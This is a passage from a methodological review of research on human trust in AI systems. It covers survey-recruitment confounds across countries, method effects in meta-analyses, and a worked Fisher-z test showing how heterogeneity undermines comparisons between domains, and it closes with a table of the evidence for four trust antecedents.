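Besides chance and culture, recruitment could explain the differences between countries. Two survey companies recruited the participants: Norstat in Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy and Poland, and Dynata in the other six countries. Average trust was lower in every Norstat country (3.01 to 3.37) than in any Dynata country (3.42 to 4.55). Most of this gap could be a difference between Europe and elsewhere, but Portugal, a European country where Dynata recruited, averaged 3.79. The Norstat samples were also older, with average ages from 49 to 52, compared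 with 37 to 47 in the Dynata samples. Norstat recruited in all three countries where autonomy predicted higher trust.

The wording of the survey statements may partly explain why relatedness came out ahead in every country. The paper's sample statement for relatedness is positive, while those for autonomy and competence are negative. The autonomy statement, for example, is that new technologies push the respondent into unwanted actions. People who tend to agree with everything would score high on relatedness and trust but low on autonomy and competence. Relatedness also predicted trust in social media companies in all twelve countries, as we would expect if some people give higher ratings than others.

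Cvetkovic and colleagues found that some predictors of trust recur in very different countries when the questions are the same. Their survey also shows that identical questions aren't enough to compare countries if the samples differ. They didn't ask about explainability, so we can't tell from their survey whether Europeans care about it more than Asians do.

People's reasons for trusting AI can differ between countries. Everett and colleagues describe a comparison in which Americans and Indians had similar overall trust. The Americans trusted algorithms less if they felt that algorithms overlooked what was distinctive about them, while familiarity with the algorithm mattered more among the Indians. Everett and colleagues warn that such results can also reflect biased samples, different habits in answering questions, or a questionnaire that works differently in each country.

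### When the studies differ more than the systems

Differences in method could produce much of the variation between domains. Biały and colleagues describe two American studies from 2020 that compared trust in AI and doctors and got opposite results for serious illness. In a survey of 264 visitors to a state fair, people trusted the two about equally in general, but trusted AI more for diagnosing cancer. In an online study, people trusted doctors more, and the gap was larger for high-risk diseases. The state-fair study suggested that people's confidence is very sensitive to how researchers describe the AI.

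In Li and colleagues' meta-analysis, with other factors held constant, acceptance was 0.27 lower when researchers measured behaviour instead of attitudes, and 0.36 higher when they paid participants extra, for example for accuracy. These effects are about as large as that of letting an AI act instead of advise (−0.34). Acceptance also rose by about 0.02 per year of publication, so if one domain's studies are on average five years older than another's, the two domains' results could differ by 0.10 for that reason alone.

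Methods matter even more if they are unevenly spread across domains. In Yu's meta-analysis, the average association between performance and trust was 0.28 for attitudes and 0.14 for behaviour. Suppose those are the true values for every kind of AI. If 80% of the studies of chatbots measure attitudes and 80% of the studies of algorithms measure behaviour, the averages will be

chatbots: 0.8 × 0.28 + 0.2 × 0.14 ≈ 0.25

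algorithms: 0.2 × 0.28 + 0.8 × 0.14 ≈ 0.17

Performance would seem to matter half as much again for chatbots, although the kind of system made no difference at all.

The evidence that human-like features affect trust more in chatbots than in cars has the same weakness. The chatbot average draws on many surveys in which users rated both how human a chatbot seemed and how much they trusted it, which tends to inflate correlations. The average for cars is a standardised mean difference, which suggests that more of its studies compared groups. The effect probably does differ between chatbots and cars, because the gap is large and a driver has other things to look at, but the true size of the difference is unknown.

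### Testing a difference between domains

Even when studies use the same methods, a few per domain are rarely enough to show that an antecedent matters more in one domain than in another. In an invented example, two domains have five studies of 120 people each, and the correlation between performance and trust averages 0.42 in the first domain and 0.30 in the second.

The usual test starts by converting each correlation to the Fisher scale, because the sampling error of a correlation depends on its size, while on the Fisher scale it depends only on the number of people. The conversion is

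Fisher value = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

This turns 0.42 into 0.448 and 0.30 into 0.310, a difference of 0.138. Each study has a sampling variance of 1 / (120 − 3) ≈ 0.0085. The variance of an average of five studies is a fifth of that, and the variance of the difference between two such averages is twice as large again:

standard error = √(2 × 0.0085 / 5) ≈ 0.058

z = 0.138 / 0.058 ≈ 2.4

A z above 1.96 is significant at the 5% level, so a reviewer could report that performance matters more in the first domain.

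This calculation assumes that all five studies in a domain measure the same true correlation. Reviews of trust hardly ever find that. Suppose the true correlations within each domain have a variance of 0.02 on the Fisher scale, a standard deviation of about 0.14. Each study then has a total variance of 0.0085 + 0.02 = 0.0285, and the result changes:

standard error = √(2 × 0.0285 / 5) ≈ 0.107

z = 0.138 / 0.107 ≈ 1.3

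The difference is no longer significant, although the correlations are the same. A variance of 0.02 is also modest. Yu's standard deviation for performance was 0.25, a variance of about 0.06, which would reduce z to about 0.8.

Recruiting more people for each study wouldn't make the difference between the two averages significant. With a million participants per study, the sampling variance would almost vanish, but the variance of 0.02 would remain, and z would be only about 1.5. With the same variance and averages, the difference would become significant at twelve studies per domain.

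Reviewers should therefore allow for heterogeneity when they compare domains, and treat a difference between two small groups of studies as a hypothesis.

### Which comparisons have evidence

The table shows how much evidence the reviews contain on four antecedents in each kind of system. "Tested directly" means researchers have measured how the antecedent relates to trust in that kind of system. "Inferred" means the evidence concerns a related factor or outcome, such as acceptance. "Untested" means the reviews contain neither kind of evidence.

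Performance is the only antecedent with direct tests in all four kinds of system. The numbers in each row come from different studies, so comparing them is not a fair test of whether the kind of system matters.

| Antecedent | Robots | Automated vehicles | Chatbots | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Tested directly: r = 0.34, d = 0.71 | Tested directly: trust fell after a failure (r ≈ 0.40) | Tested directly: r = 0.43 | Tested directly: stated accuracy affected trust |
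| Anthropomorphism | Tested directly: r = 0.14 to 0.17 | Tested directly: r ≈ 0.02 | Tested directly: r = 0.28 | Untested: software with a persona counts as a chatbot |
| Explainability | Inferred from explanations after errors | Inferred from screens that show the planned path | Inferred from citations and signals of uncertainty | Tested directly: mixed results among physicians |
| Level of automation | Tested directly: adaptive automation raised trust in one study | Inferred from acceptance of full and partial automation | Untested | Inferred from lower acceptance of AI that acts than of AI that advises |
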